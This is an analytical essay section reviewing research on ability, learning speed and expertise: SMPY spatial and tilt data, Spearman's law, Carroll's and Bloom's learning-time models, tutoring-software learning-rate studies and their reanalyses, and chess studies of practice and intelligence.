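The SAT doesn't measure spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes in the mind. *Spatial Ability* (Webb, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) calls it a neglected dimension of talent searches. In the late 1970s SMPY gave spatial tests to 563 of its participants, and more than 30 years later Kell, Lubinski, Benbow and James Steiger compared the results with the participants' patents and academic publications. Mathematical and verbal scores together accounted for 10.8 percent of the variation among these outcomes, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.6 percent.

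This is a larger gain than specific abilities gave in the Air Force's training courses, perhaps because the researchers were predicting the kind of achievement rather than the grade in a single course. More than 80 percent of the variation was still unexplained. Lubinski, quoted by ScienceBlog, estimates that current talent searches miss about half of the top 1 percent in spatial ability, so we can learn little from SMPY about people who excel at picturing shapes but not at mathematics or words. We also can't tell from SAT scores which of the top 1 in 10,000 would have struggled in surgery or engineering because of weak spatial skill.

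### Differences within the top 1 percent

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) reject the common assumption that more ability makes no further difference above a certain level, such as an IQ of 120. They divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants into quarters by their total SAT score at 13 and compared what each quarter had achieved more than 25 years later. In the interview with Schweizer Monat, Benbow described the differences between the top and bottom quarters as "huge". By Park's estimate, the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of IQ, from about 137 to over 200, so ability varies widely even within this group.

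The differences in ability are clearest for rare achievements. People who took humanities doctorates had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the other participants in ability level, and those with tenure-track posts in science had scored 1.09 above. But participants who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree, in either field, scored no higher or lower than everyone else. Within the top 1 percent, then, extra ability improves a person's chances of an outstanding career, but these figures show no sign that it matters for completing an ordinary degree. The claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job requires only success at the level of an ordinary degree, or a little above it.

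### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman suspected that g explains less of the difference in test scores among more able people. In 1927 he compared 78 children of average ability with 22 who had intellectual disabilities. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the disabled group and 0.47 in the average group. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One interpretation is that a severe general weakness holds down every score, while the abilities of people without it can vary more independently.

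Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from a hundred years of research. They found that correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on g both fall as ability rises, and that the effect's size has barely changed over the century. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* points out that only a little more than half of those studies directly confirmed the law.

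The way researchers test the law can also produce the pattern. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, object that the supporting studies tended to compare people of very low ability (IQs below 78) with everyone else, and used tests that distinguish poorly among able people. If a vocabulary test is so easy that every able person gets 38 or 39 out of 40, their scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Range restriction also weakens correlations. The law is probably true in a weak form, but the size of the effect at the very top is uncertain.

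SMPY can't settle the question, because its entry rule favours children with uneven scores. A child who scores 710 in mathematics and 500 in the verbal part enters the third cohort, while a child who scores 690 and 620 does not.

Suppose the law is true, and the correlation between two abilities falls from 0.5 in the population to 0.3 among the very able. If scores are still as spread out, the standard deviation of the gap between a person's two abilities is 15 × √(2 × (1 − r)) IQ points, where r is the correlation, so it rises from 15 points to almost 18. Someone who averages 150 might then have one ability at 159 and the other at 141. Even the weaker one exceeds that of more than 99 percent of people, so this person could probably still learn work that depends on it. The law would do more to weaken the conclusion that a single capacity explains the breadth of very able people, because g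 would explain less about their abilities than about other people's.

### Do aptitudes limit people or guide their choices?

Kell and colleagues think that people in the top 1 in 10,000 "tend to choose" work that suits their relative strengths, rather than being unable to do other work. They note that nearly all of these people surpassed most holders of doctorates, in any discipline, in both mathematical and verbal reasoning. On this view, a boy in this group who is better with words than with numbers and grows up to write novels could probably have become an engineer, but preferred writing because people often enjoy what they do best.

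In Park's table, children who later took humanities doctorates averaged 553 in mathematics, 22 points below those who completed ordinary science degrees and well above the cut-off for the top 0.5 percent. Those who later took science doctorates averaged 499 in the verbal part, against 497 for people with ordinary humanities degrees. At 12, then, the typical member of each doctoral group was about as good at the other group's subject as people who went on to take an ordinary degree in it.

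On the other hand, the difference in tilt is more than twice as large for doctorates as for ordinary degrees. We would expect this if people working against their strengths were more likely to drop out or fall behind. But it could also happen if the people with the most lopsided abilities were the most eager to continue, because they weren't drawn to any other subject. The most I can conclude is that tilt may well limit who reaches the top of a field, but there is little sign that it keeps people this able from becoming competent.

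Upbringing is another possible cause. In SMPY, boys tilted towards mathematics by 0.72 standard deviations more than girls did, and 10.6 percent of the men but only 1.3 percent of the women held patents. Parents and teachers in the 1970s may have steered girls away from engineering regardless of their scores. Men made up roughly 94 percent of the patent holders and 54 percent of the authors. That difference would account for about a sixth of the gap in tilt between patent holders and authors.

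Researchers could separate capacity from preference by comparing people with the same mathematical score but different verbal scores. A high verbal score should make people less likely to become physicists if they follow their relative strengths, but not if mathematical ability is the only limit on who can become one. Ming-Te Wang, Jacquelynne Eccles and Sarah Kenny made a comparison of this kind in 2013 with 1,490 Americans, whom a national study had followed from the last year of school to age 33. Among those who were good at mathematics, people with high verbal ability were less likely to work in science and technology than those with moderate verbal ability. Being good with words had evidently not made them worse at mathematics, so preference must explain at least part of the effect of tilt.

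Their comparison concerns who enters a field, but whether the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job also depends on how they perform once they are in it. The best evidence would come from people who had to study a subject against their tilt. Some countries allocate university places by exam rank, so an applicant who narrowly misses a place in literature may end up in engineering. Such students could be compared with classmates who had the same mathematical and spatial scores but wanted to study engineering. If both groups qualified as engineers equally often, tilt would be mostly a matter of preference. If the reluctant students failed much more often despite working as hard, tilt would look like a limit.

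## How much learning speed varies: from Carroll's 1963 model to tutoring-software data

A reluctant engineering student may eventually qualify but take six years to finish a four-year degree. Whether she counts for or against the learnability claim depends on what "given time" means. So we need to know how much people differ in the time they need to learn the same thing, and how that time compares with the length of a career.

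### Carroll's model of school learning

The American psychologist John Carroll proposed in 1963 that aptitude is a matter of time. A pupil's aptitude for a task, in his sense, is the time the pupil needs to learn it to a set standard under good teaching. The less time, the higher the aptitude. Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, gives Carroll's central formula as

school learning = f(time spent ÷ time needed).

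The letter f means "a function of". Learning increases with the ratio of time spent to time needed and is complete when the two are equal, though Carroll didn't specify the function's shape.

Time needed depends on aptitude, the quality of the teaching and the pupil's ability to understand instruction. Time spent depends on opportunity (the time the school allows) and perseverance (the time the pupil is willing to work). Suppose a pupil needs 20 hours to learn long division, the school allows 15 and she is willing to work for 10. Her ratio of time spent to time needed is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If confusing lessons raise the time she needs to 25 hours, the ratio falls to 0.4. *Time & Learning Theory* summarises a 1985 experiment in which Maribeth Gettinger found that children of about ten who spent less time on a task than they needed learned less of it and remembered less a week later.

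Carroll's model neither supports nor contradicts the single-capacity conclusion. He thought that understanding instruction depends on general intelligence and verbal ability, but he let aptitude differ from task to task, so the same pupil could need little time for algebra and a great deal for French. If "given time" means all the time a person needs, the ratio in his formula is 1 for anyone who needs a finite amount, and the learnability claim is true of them by definition.

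### Bloom's mastery learning and Arlin's objection

Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, turned Carroll's model into a teaching method called mastery learning. The teacher divides a course into units of a week or two and tests the class after each one. Pupils who score below about 80 or 90 percent get extra teaching on what they missed and then take another test. Cox and Dunn (1979), who criticised how schools carried out the method, trace it to Carroll's idea that aptitude predicts how long a pupil will take rather than how far the pupil will get.

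By 1976 Bloom had concluded that almost everyone can learn what anyone can learn, given the right earlier preparation and present teaching. Havighurst's review of Bloom's book, also titled *Human characteristics and school learning*, gives the share as about 95 percent of pupils. Bloom set aside the 2 or 3 percent with severe difficulties and the 1 or 2 percent who learn so unusually well that his theory might not apply to them. The claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job is about this last group.

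Bloom (1984) reported that the average pupil in a mastery class did better than 84 percent of pupils in an ordinary class, even with the same teacher. Slavin (1987), in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, looked only at school trials that lasted four weeks or more. He found essentially no benefit on standardized tests and a moderate one on tests the experimenters had written.

Bloom also expected pupils to become more alike in speed, because those who master one unit start the next equally well prepared. The educational psychologist Marshall Arlin disputed this in 1984. He measured how long pupils took under mastery teaching and found that the slower ones kept needing considerably more time, with no sign that the gap would disappear. A teacher can then make the fast pupils wait, or let them move on and accept unequal achievement. In 1983, Arlin and Webster had found that pupils taught to mastery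 learned more than others but took about twice as long.

Bloom could still be right about what pupils could eventually learn, but Arlin's objection means that slower pupils need more time to reach the same results, and that the extra time increases with the length of the course. It is easier for a school to add a few hours for fractions than for a medical school to add ten years.

### Koedinger and colleagues: 1.3 million answers

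Teaching software records every answer a student gives, so researchers can count practice directly. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1.3 million answers by 6,946 learners, who ranged from late primary school to college. The records came from 27 datasets (16 in mathematics, six in language and five in science). The team had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast.

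The researchers divided each subject into small skills called knowledge components. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, a student must know to multiply before subtracting and must be able to subtract. Each problem that used a skill counted as one opportunity to practise it. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right on the first attempt without a hint. The software then gave feedback.

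Accuracy can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100 percent. The team therefore worked in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 50 percent is 0 on this scale, 65 percent is about 0.6 and 80 percent is about 1.4. Their model is

log odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T,

where T is the number of earlier opportunities the student has had on that skill. The first bracket is the starting level. It adds together the typical start (θ), the student's own departure from it (θᵢ) and the skill's departure (βₖ). The second bracket is the learning rate, which likewise consists of a typical rate (δ), the student's departure (δᵢ) and the skill's (γₖ).

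The typical student started at about 65 percent correct, even after lectures or readings, and needed about seven opportunities to reach 80 percent, which the researchers counted as mastery. The table shows medians across the datasets for students at different points in the range.

| | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 55% | 66% | 75% |
| Opportunities to mastery, by starting level | 13.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
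| Gain per opportunity, in percentage points | 1.70 | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| Opportunities to mastery, by learning rate | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Students at the 25th percentile in starting level needed more than three times as much practice as those at the 75th. Students at the 25th percentile in learning rate needed one more practice opportunity than those at the 75th. Learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. Koedinger and colleagues also tested their model on artificial data in which students learned at very different speeds, and it detected the differences. They concluded that, with good conditions and enough practice, "anyone can learn anything they want".

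Other teams have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who all work for the tutoring-software company Carnegie Learning, confirmed it with more than 15,000 students in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports on 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weak mathematics started lower but learned chemistry at nearly the same rate as the others, even on topics that used a lot of mathematics. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 15 percentage points in starting accuracy, but about a quarter of a percentage point in gain per practice opportunity.

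### Two learners with the paper's own numbers

The model gives the number of opportunities a learner needs as the distance to the target divided by the learning rate:

opportunities = (1.386 − starting log odds) ÷ rate,

because 1.386 is the log odds of 80 percent. The median learning rate in the paper is 0.09 log odds per opportunity.

Suppose two learners both improve at that rate, but one starts at 55 percent and the other at 75 percent. Their starting log odds are 0.21 and 1.11. The first needs 1.18 ÷ 0.09, or about 13 opportunities, and the second needs 0.28 ÷ 0.09, or about three.

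Now let both start at 65 percent (0.638) but learn at different rates. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles in rate was 0.018, so 0.081 and 0.099 are reasonable values. The slower learner needs 0.748 ÷ 0.081, or 9.2 opportunities, and the faster one 7.6. (The published figures are 7.9 and 6.9, because the researchers calculated the times within each dataset before taking the median.)

The difference in learning rate looks unimportant because the target, 80 percent correct, is low. A head start is worth ten opportunities whatever the target, but the gap produced by a difference in rate grows with the distance to the target. If the standard is 99 percent correct, the slower learner needs 49 opportunities and the faster one 40, a gap of nine. The slower learner needs 22 percent more practice at any target, which would add more than two years to a ten-year training.

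We can also learn little about the extremes from the middle half of students. The typical standard deviation of learning rates in the paper was 0.015. If rates follow a bell curve, the fastest 1 percent improve by at least 0.125 log odds per opportunity and the slowest 1 percent by at most 0.055. From the same start, a student improving by 0.125 would reach mastery in six opportunities, while one improving by 0.055 would need more than thirteen. Justin Skycak, who works on the mathematics software Math Academy, similarly argues in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests.

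### Who was in the data, and what the starting level hides

The students had all enrolled in the courses, and most had met the entry requirements. The Hechinger Report notes that the research did not cover children with disabilities. People who would learn the material very slowly are less likely to take a course, so learning rates probably vary more in the whole population than among these students. This is the same range restriction that occurs with trainee pilots.

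Skycak's more serious objection is that the researchers measured students' starting level after the lectures and readings. A student who understands a lecture at once might begin practice at 75 percent, and a classmate who follows little of it at 55 percent. The model treats the whole gap as a difference in starting level, although part of it may be a difference in how fast the two learned from the lecture. Koedinger and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to earlier experience, such as discussing fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They acknowledge that testing this would require counting students' learning opportunities before the course.

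The Air Force results give some support to Skycak's view. Few recruits can have known much about radar before the course, yet general ability strongly predicted their grades. If everyone learns at nearly the same rate, the high scorers must have arrived with more useful background knowledge, such as mathematics, or taken in more from the lessons.

The skills in the data are also very small, such as choosing between "a" and "the". A barrister has to combine hundreds of such skills and notice which ones a case calls for, and the data don't measure how people differ in doing that. The study counts practice opportunities rather than minutes, so two students who each need eight problems have the same learning rate even if one spends two minutes on each problem and the other spends ten.

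### Lee and colleagues refit the model

When a student has answered only a few questions, the model pulls its estimate of their learning rate towards the group average, because a few answers could easily mislead. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes sense for judging an individual, but it makes students look more alike than they are. Shrinkage had little effect in one dataset, where the median student had given 1,787 answers, but it pulled the individual estimates close to the average in another, where the median was seven.

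In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original results. They then measured the spread in a way that avoids shrinkage, and tested whether it depends on how much of each student's practice is included. Some students had practised a skill only a few times, and others more than 300 times. In one online course, 16 percent of the practice sequences contained 80 percent of the answers.

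When they kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118 percent across the 20 usable datasets, while the spread in starting level hardly changed. The average learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126. They could analyse short and long sequences separately in nine datasets, and in all nine, students' learning rates varied more in the short sequences. In one geometry course, the standard deviation of learning rate was 0.095 for short sequences and 0.013 for long ones.

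Part of the reason may be that people usually improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to 100 attempts is nearly flat, so it hides differences in the first few. Many tutoring programs also stop giving practice on a skill once a student has mastered it, so quick learners have shorter records than struggling ones.

The next table repeats the example of two learners who both start at 65 percent, one at the 25th percentile in learning rate and the other at the 75th. The two rows from Lee and colleagues are rough because they are based on an assumed bell curve and combine medians from different datasets.

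| Estimate | Slower rate | Faster rate | Opportunities, slower learner | Opportunities, faster learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.099 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, all attempts | 0.073 | 0.107 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, first ten attempts | 0.089 | 0.163 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the slower learner needs about 80 percent more practice instead of about 20 percent. Lee and colleagues regard the true size of the differences as an open question. They point out that the replication by Simpson and colleagues doesn't settle it, because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

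The finding that students differ widely in where they start is solid, but the finding that they hardly differ in learning speed is much less certain. It is too weak a basis for claiming that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job. Even if it were right, it wouldn't set the smartest people apart, because anyone with enough practice could learn the job. It also wouldn't show that a single capacity underlies learning in different subjects. Each dataset covers one course, so we can't see whether a student who learned geometry quickly would also have learned Chinese vocabulary quickly.

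### Why finite time matters

A surgeon might enter medical school at 19 and become a consultant at 34. Someone who learned at half that speed would reach the same post at 49, and someone who learned at a third of it would reach it at 64. All three could learn surgery given enough time, but no hospital would train the slowest. Differences this large are plausible, since chess players differ several-fold in the hours they need to reach master level.

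Skills also go out of date. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found in 2020 that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start with a large pay advantage but lose more than half of it within about ten years. They attribute this to new technology, which makes the graduates' skills less useful.

In a changing field, someone who learns too slowly can never master all the current material, even with unlimited time. Suppose a tenth of what a person knows about a field becomes useless each year. Someone who can learn a fifth of the field in a year of full-time study will know all the current material after about seven years. Someone who learns a tenth of it a year will get closer and closer to knowing it all but never get there, because their old knowledge eventually goes out of date almost as fast as they learn new material. Someone who learns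 a twentieth a year will never know more than half.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower field and working with others. Jones found both responses in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors were older at their first patent, switched fields less often and worked in larger teams.

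Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) studied Nobel Prize winners and other famous inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century began producing important work about eight years later in life than those at its beginning, and they did not make up for the late start by producing more when they were older. Longer degree courses and slower academic careers could explain some of the delay, but the combination of later starts, narrower fields and bigger teams is what we would expect if people had more to learn before they could contribute. It also resembles what Galton saw at Cambridge, where no one could come first in both mathematics and classics any more.

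The burden falls mainly on people who want to extend a field. A family doctor doesn't need to know everything medical researchers have discovered, and professions can shorten the time it takes to become competent by writing better textbooks and splitting into specialties. Jones's evidence therefore counts much more against the idea that one person could reach the frontier of many fields than against the idea that an able person could become competent in any one of them.

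### What unlimited time makes trivial

If time is unlimited, the claim that a very able person could become competent in any one profession is close to trivial. The only people who would fail are those who stop improving before they reach the standard. The claim also isn't specific to the smartest people, since Bloom thought nearly all pupils could learn what any pupil can, though he had only the school curriculum in mind.

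Even then, we need evidence that learners don't stop improving before they reach the target. Koedinger's model can't provide that evidence, because it assumes progress follows a straight line, and a straight line with any upward slope eventually reaches any target. In the long practice sequences that Lee and colleagues analysed, the average learning rate was practically zero in several courses. Some of those students may have already mastered the skill, but researchers who study tutoring software have described "wheel-spinning", in which students keep practising without getting better.

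Extra training time also helps less when the standard includes speed. An air traffic controller has to decide within seconds, however many years the training took. Saying that someone could become world-class is a substantial claim even if they have unlimited time, because their rivals keep practising too. The claim that one person could learn every profession is trivial only if that person never dies or forgets and the professions never change.

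The claim that the smartest people could become competent in any one profession becomes substantial again if they have only the normal training period and a few years of practice. It then implies that they can learn fast enough in every profession, including those that suit them least. The tutoring data can't test this, because the researchers didn't know which students were in the top 1 percent of ability and had no record of anyone learning a whole profession.

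## Chess: how far ability and practice explain mastery

The tutoring data cover small skills and short courses, but chess players have left records of learning one demanding skill from the first moves to the highest level anyone reaches. A player's Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rises when the player does better against an opponent than their two ratings predict, and falls when the player does worse. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

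Beginners usually have chess ratings below 800. Experts start at 2000, masters at 2200 and grandmasters at about 2500. Because all players are rated on the same scale, researchers can study separately what it takes to become competent, expert and world class.

### What masters remember

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three could place only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner.

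The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess rather than from a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see a board as a handful of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. A castled king behind its pawns is four or five pieces to a beginner but one item to a master. The players' timing supported this, since they put down several related pieces in quick succession and then paused before the next group. Simon estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. Many of these patterns also bring a good move to mind, so the master doesn't have to calculate every possibility.

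Three players are a very small sample. Later experiments with more players found that masters remember random boards slightly better, probably because a few familiar patterns appear by chance. The main result has lasted, though. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, higher-rated players remembered larger chunks from real games, but players' ratings did not correlate with the size of the chunks from random boards.

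Chess masters learn patterns that are highly specific to chess and would not help them in a courtroom. This leaves open whether one general capacity determines how fast people learn such patterns.

### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that parents could raise any healthy child to be a prodigy if they started early and specialised. He had studied the lives of several hundred eminent people, and he announced his plan to do so before he had children. He and his wife Klára, a teacher, taught their three daughters at home in Budapest and chose chess partly because its results are hard to dispute.

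Susan, born in 1969, became a grandmaster and women's world champion. Sofia, born in 1974, became an international master, the title below grandmaster. Judit, born in 1976, started intensive practice at four and became a grandmaster at 15 years and four months, the youngest ever at the time. She later ranked eighth in the world, and no other woman has reached the top ten.

Polgár chose his method before he could know whether his children were gifted, so the case is better evidence than a prodigy noticed afterwards. It proves that a child brought up this way can become world class, and it discredited the common view at the time that women could not play at that level. But it can't show that any healthy child would have done as well. The sisters shared genes as well as training, and nobody has counted the parents who tried something similar and failed. Even if only half of all children could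 succeed with this training, three children picked at random would all succeed one time in eight, and three sisters would do so more often because they are alike.

A fair test would have needed unrelated children. A Dutch businessman, Joop van Oosterom, offered to help Polgár adopt three boys from a poor country and raise them the same way, but Klára was against it.

The sisters also reached different levels. Judit's rating peaked at 2735 and Sofia's at 2505, so Judit would be expected to score about 79 percent against her sister. Talent could explain the gap, but so could Judit being keener, or their father having become a better coach by the time he taught her, the youngest.

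### Ericsson's theory of deliberate practice

The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson turned a belief much like Polgár's into a scientific theory. In an earlier experiment, he and Chase had an ordinary student practise remembering strings of digits. After more than 200 hours, the student could repeat 79 digits instead of seven. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone. By age 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours and the good ones about 5,300.

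Ericsson and his colleagues called the effective kind of work "deliberate practice". It is designed to improve performance, with feedback and tasks at the edge of current skill. It is tiring, so people can keep it up for only a few hours a day. They argued that differences in how much of it people do largely explain why some become better than others. Ericsson later wrote that, apart from body size, one could explain elite performance "among healthy children without recourse to unique talent". He accepted that inherited differences play a role in motivation, but not in cognitive ability.

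This strong form of the theory, like Bloom's view of school learning, would make the learnability claim true of nearly everyone.

Data from Argentine chess players are hard to reconcile with the view that practice alone explains mastery. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had studied and played in each year of their lives. The 34 who gave usable figures for reaching master level had needed 11,053 hours on average. The fastest needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

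Players have to recall these hours from years or decades earlier, so part of the spread is error. Ericsson reasonably objected that playing games isn't deliberate practice, but the spread is even wider for study alone, from 728 to 16,120 hours.

A person can improve greatly through practice even if hours of practice explain little of the difference between people. If every pianist improves with each hour of practice but some improve much faster than others, the best pianist may have practised less than the worst. The digit experiment shows only that practice can improve one person's performance, while Ericsson's strong claim is about differences between people.

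Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested that claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), which pooled 88 studies. They later corrected some of their figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the new ones. The last column shows the correlation that corresponds to each corrected share.

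| Field | Variance explained by practice, 2014 | After correction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 0.49 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 0.48 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 0.10 |

Across all fields the share was 14 percent. The figure for professions means only that extra hours of organised practice predicted little about who was better. Everyone in such a study has already trained, and the hours are hard to measure, so the figure doesn't show that people can become surgeons or pilots without practising.

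Macnamara and Megha Maitra also repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019) and did not find the gap in practice time between the best and the good violinists. They point out that even in the original data, some of the best violinists must have practised less than some of the good ones.

### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson replied that Macnamara and her colleagues had measured something other than deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell set four conditions for it: a qualified teacher trains the learner individually, the learner can picture the goal, the exercise gives immediate feedback, and the learner makes repeated, revised attempts. They call practice that a learner plans alone "purposeful", a coach's session for a whole team "structured", and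 simply playing or doing the job "naïve". In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson complained that the 88 studies had counted lectures and private study as deliberate practice.

Ericsson and Harwell kept only the 14 studies that measured deliberate or purposeful practice. In these, practice correlated 0.54 with performance and accounted for 29 percent of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error, assuming a reliability of 0.60 for remembered hours and 0.80 for performance. Dividing 0.54 by the square root of 0.60 × 0.80 gives a correlation of 0.78, which accounts for 61 percent of the variance.

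This result depends heavily on the reliability figure of 0.60. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of such estimates at 0.70 to 0.80 or higher. With 0.80 for both measures, the share falls to 46 percent. They also found that in 2014 Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had used as evidence for the theory. If a teacher's guidance is what makes practice effective, deliberate practice should predict performance clearly better than purposeful practice. The correlations were 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, too close to tell apart. Burgoyne (2019) reanalysed a major study of chess practice and likewise found no evidence that formal instruction makes serious study more effective.

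Ericsson was right that an hour of casual play should not count the same as an hour with a good teacher. Ericsson and Harwell cite older professional pianists who had practised alone for almost 58,000 hours, over three times as long as younger ones, but played no better because they had mostly been maintaining their skill. They suspect that some slow chess masters had similar years of half-hearted study, which could explain part of the eightfold spread in masters' practice hours. But even their own estimate that practice explains 61 percent of the variance leaves more than a third to something else. That estimate may also exaggerate the effect of practice, because children who improve quickly get more encouragement and so practise more.

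### Intelligence and chess skill

Intelligence is an obvious candidate for the rest. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability. (Clever people may simply be more likely to take up the game, and whether chess lessons improve children's school results is a question about transfer.)

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants to see whether ability also separates good players from weaker ones. The average correlation was 0.24, which means ability accounted for 6 percent of the variance in chess skill. The correlation was similar for reasoning, vocabulary and general knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. It was highest for tests with numbers, at 0.35, and only 0.13 for visual and spatial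 tests, although chess looks like a spatial game.

The correlation with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, changed with age and level.

| Players | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Without a ranking | 0.32 |
| With a ranking | 0.14 |
| Ranked, group average below 2000 | 0.10 |
| Ranked, group average 2000 or more | −0.10 |

The figures for adults and for the two rating bands are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Reasoning seems to help beginners and matter less once players have stored enough patterns to recognise what to do. This fits Chase and Simon's theory, and Ericsson predicted the same thing.

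However, the comparison can't separate age from skill level, because all the adults had rankings and most of the children did not. Researchers measured the unranked players' skill mainly with chess puzzles, which resemble a reasoning test more than a tournament does. The ranked players also varied less in skill than players in general, so range restriction is a problem too.

Selection can make the correlation between ability and skill negative. Suppose one player reaches a rating of 2200 by learning quickly and another by practising for twice as many hours. Among players at that level, those with less ability will tend to have practised more. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found this in 2007 in a small group of elite young players. The more intelligent children had practised less and had lower ratings, and the correlation between IQ and skill was −0.51. Leaving out that group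 raises Burgoyne and colleagues' average correlation for full IQ tests from 0.10 to 0.24.

Chess may also be a poor guide to professions in this respect. Burgoyne and colleagues note that in ordinary jobs, general ability predicts performance about as well among experienced workers as among new ones. Stored patterns can replace much of a chess player's reasoning because the pieces and rules are the same in every game, whereas a barrister or an engineer more often faces a problem that no stored pattern fits.

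### Young prodigies and adult champions

Outstanding chess results in childhood predict adult success less well than the Polgár story suggests. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. For chess, they followed 77 children who had ranked in the world's top ten under 14, and traced the childhood rankings of 26 adults who had been in the senior top ten. They report that the two groups were nearly 90 percent different people.

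That percentage understates the overlap, because it divides the number of people in both groups by the number in either. If the overlap is 11 percent by this measure and the groups are equally large, about a fifth of each group also belongs to the other. So many children play chess that a one in five chance of reaching the world's top ten is far higher than a typical young player's. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge the same point for sport, where the odds of reaching senior international championships were about 49 times higher for athletes who had reached junior ones than for others.

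Their more surprising claim is that, among the very best, those who reached the highest level started more slowly. At 14, chess players who later reached the world's top three were rated 62 points below those who peaked at fourth to tenth, but they ended up 48 points above them. Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction can weaken a correlation but would not reverse it in this way. They may be right about the pattern across all fields, where the evidence comes mostly from large samples of athletes, but the chess groups had only 15 and nine players. If ratings at 14 vary by about 100 points within each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 62 or more roughly one time in seven. The groups could also differ in when they were born, and players born later had stronger computers to learn from.

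The review found that world-class athletes, scientists and composers had more varied early experience than those just below them, but it has no such data for chess. One of its explanations is that people who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them best. This would support William James's view that great careers depend on a good match.

### Competence, expert standard and world class

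The chess level closest to working competence is the one just below expert, rated 1800 to 2000. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching it takes 1,000 to 5,000 hours. At 1,500 hours a year, that is less than three and a half years, well within the time a profession allows for training. Even among the Argentine players who took up chess seriously after the age of 12, 54.5 percent reached 2000. The share among everyone who tries must be lower, because the researchers recruited people who were still playing. Still, a very able adult with a few years to train would probably reach this level, and so would many people of more ordinary ability.

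Reaching master level is much less certain. At the same 1,500 hours a year, the average Argentine master needed more than seven years and the slowest nearly 16. Nobody gave these players intelligence tests, so we don't know whether any of those who failed to become masters after 25,000 hours were in the top 1 percent for intelligence. But high ability can't be much of a guarantee, because with a correlation of 0.24 between ability and rating, a player two standard deviations above the average player in ability would rate only about 100 points higher on average, half the distance from expert to master. This counts only partly against the claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job, because masters are roughly the top 1 percent of a country's tournament players, a far more exclusive standard than a licence to practise law.

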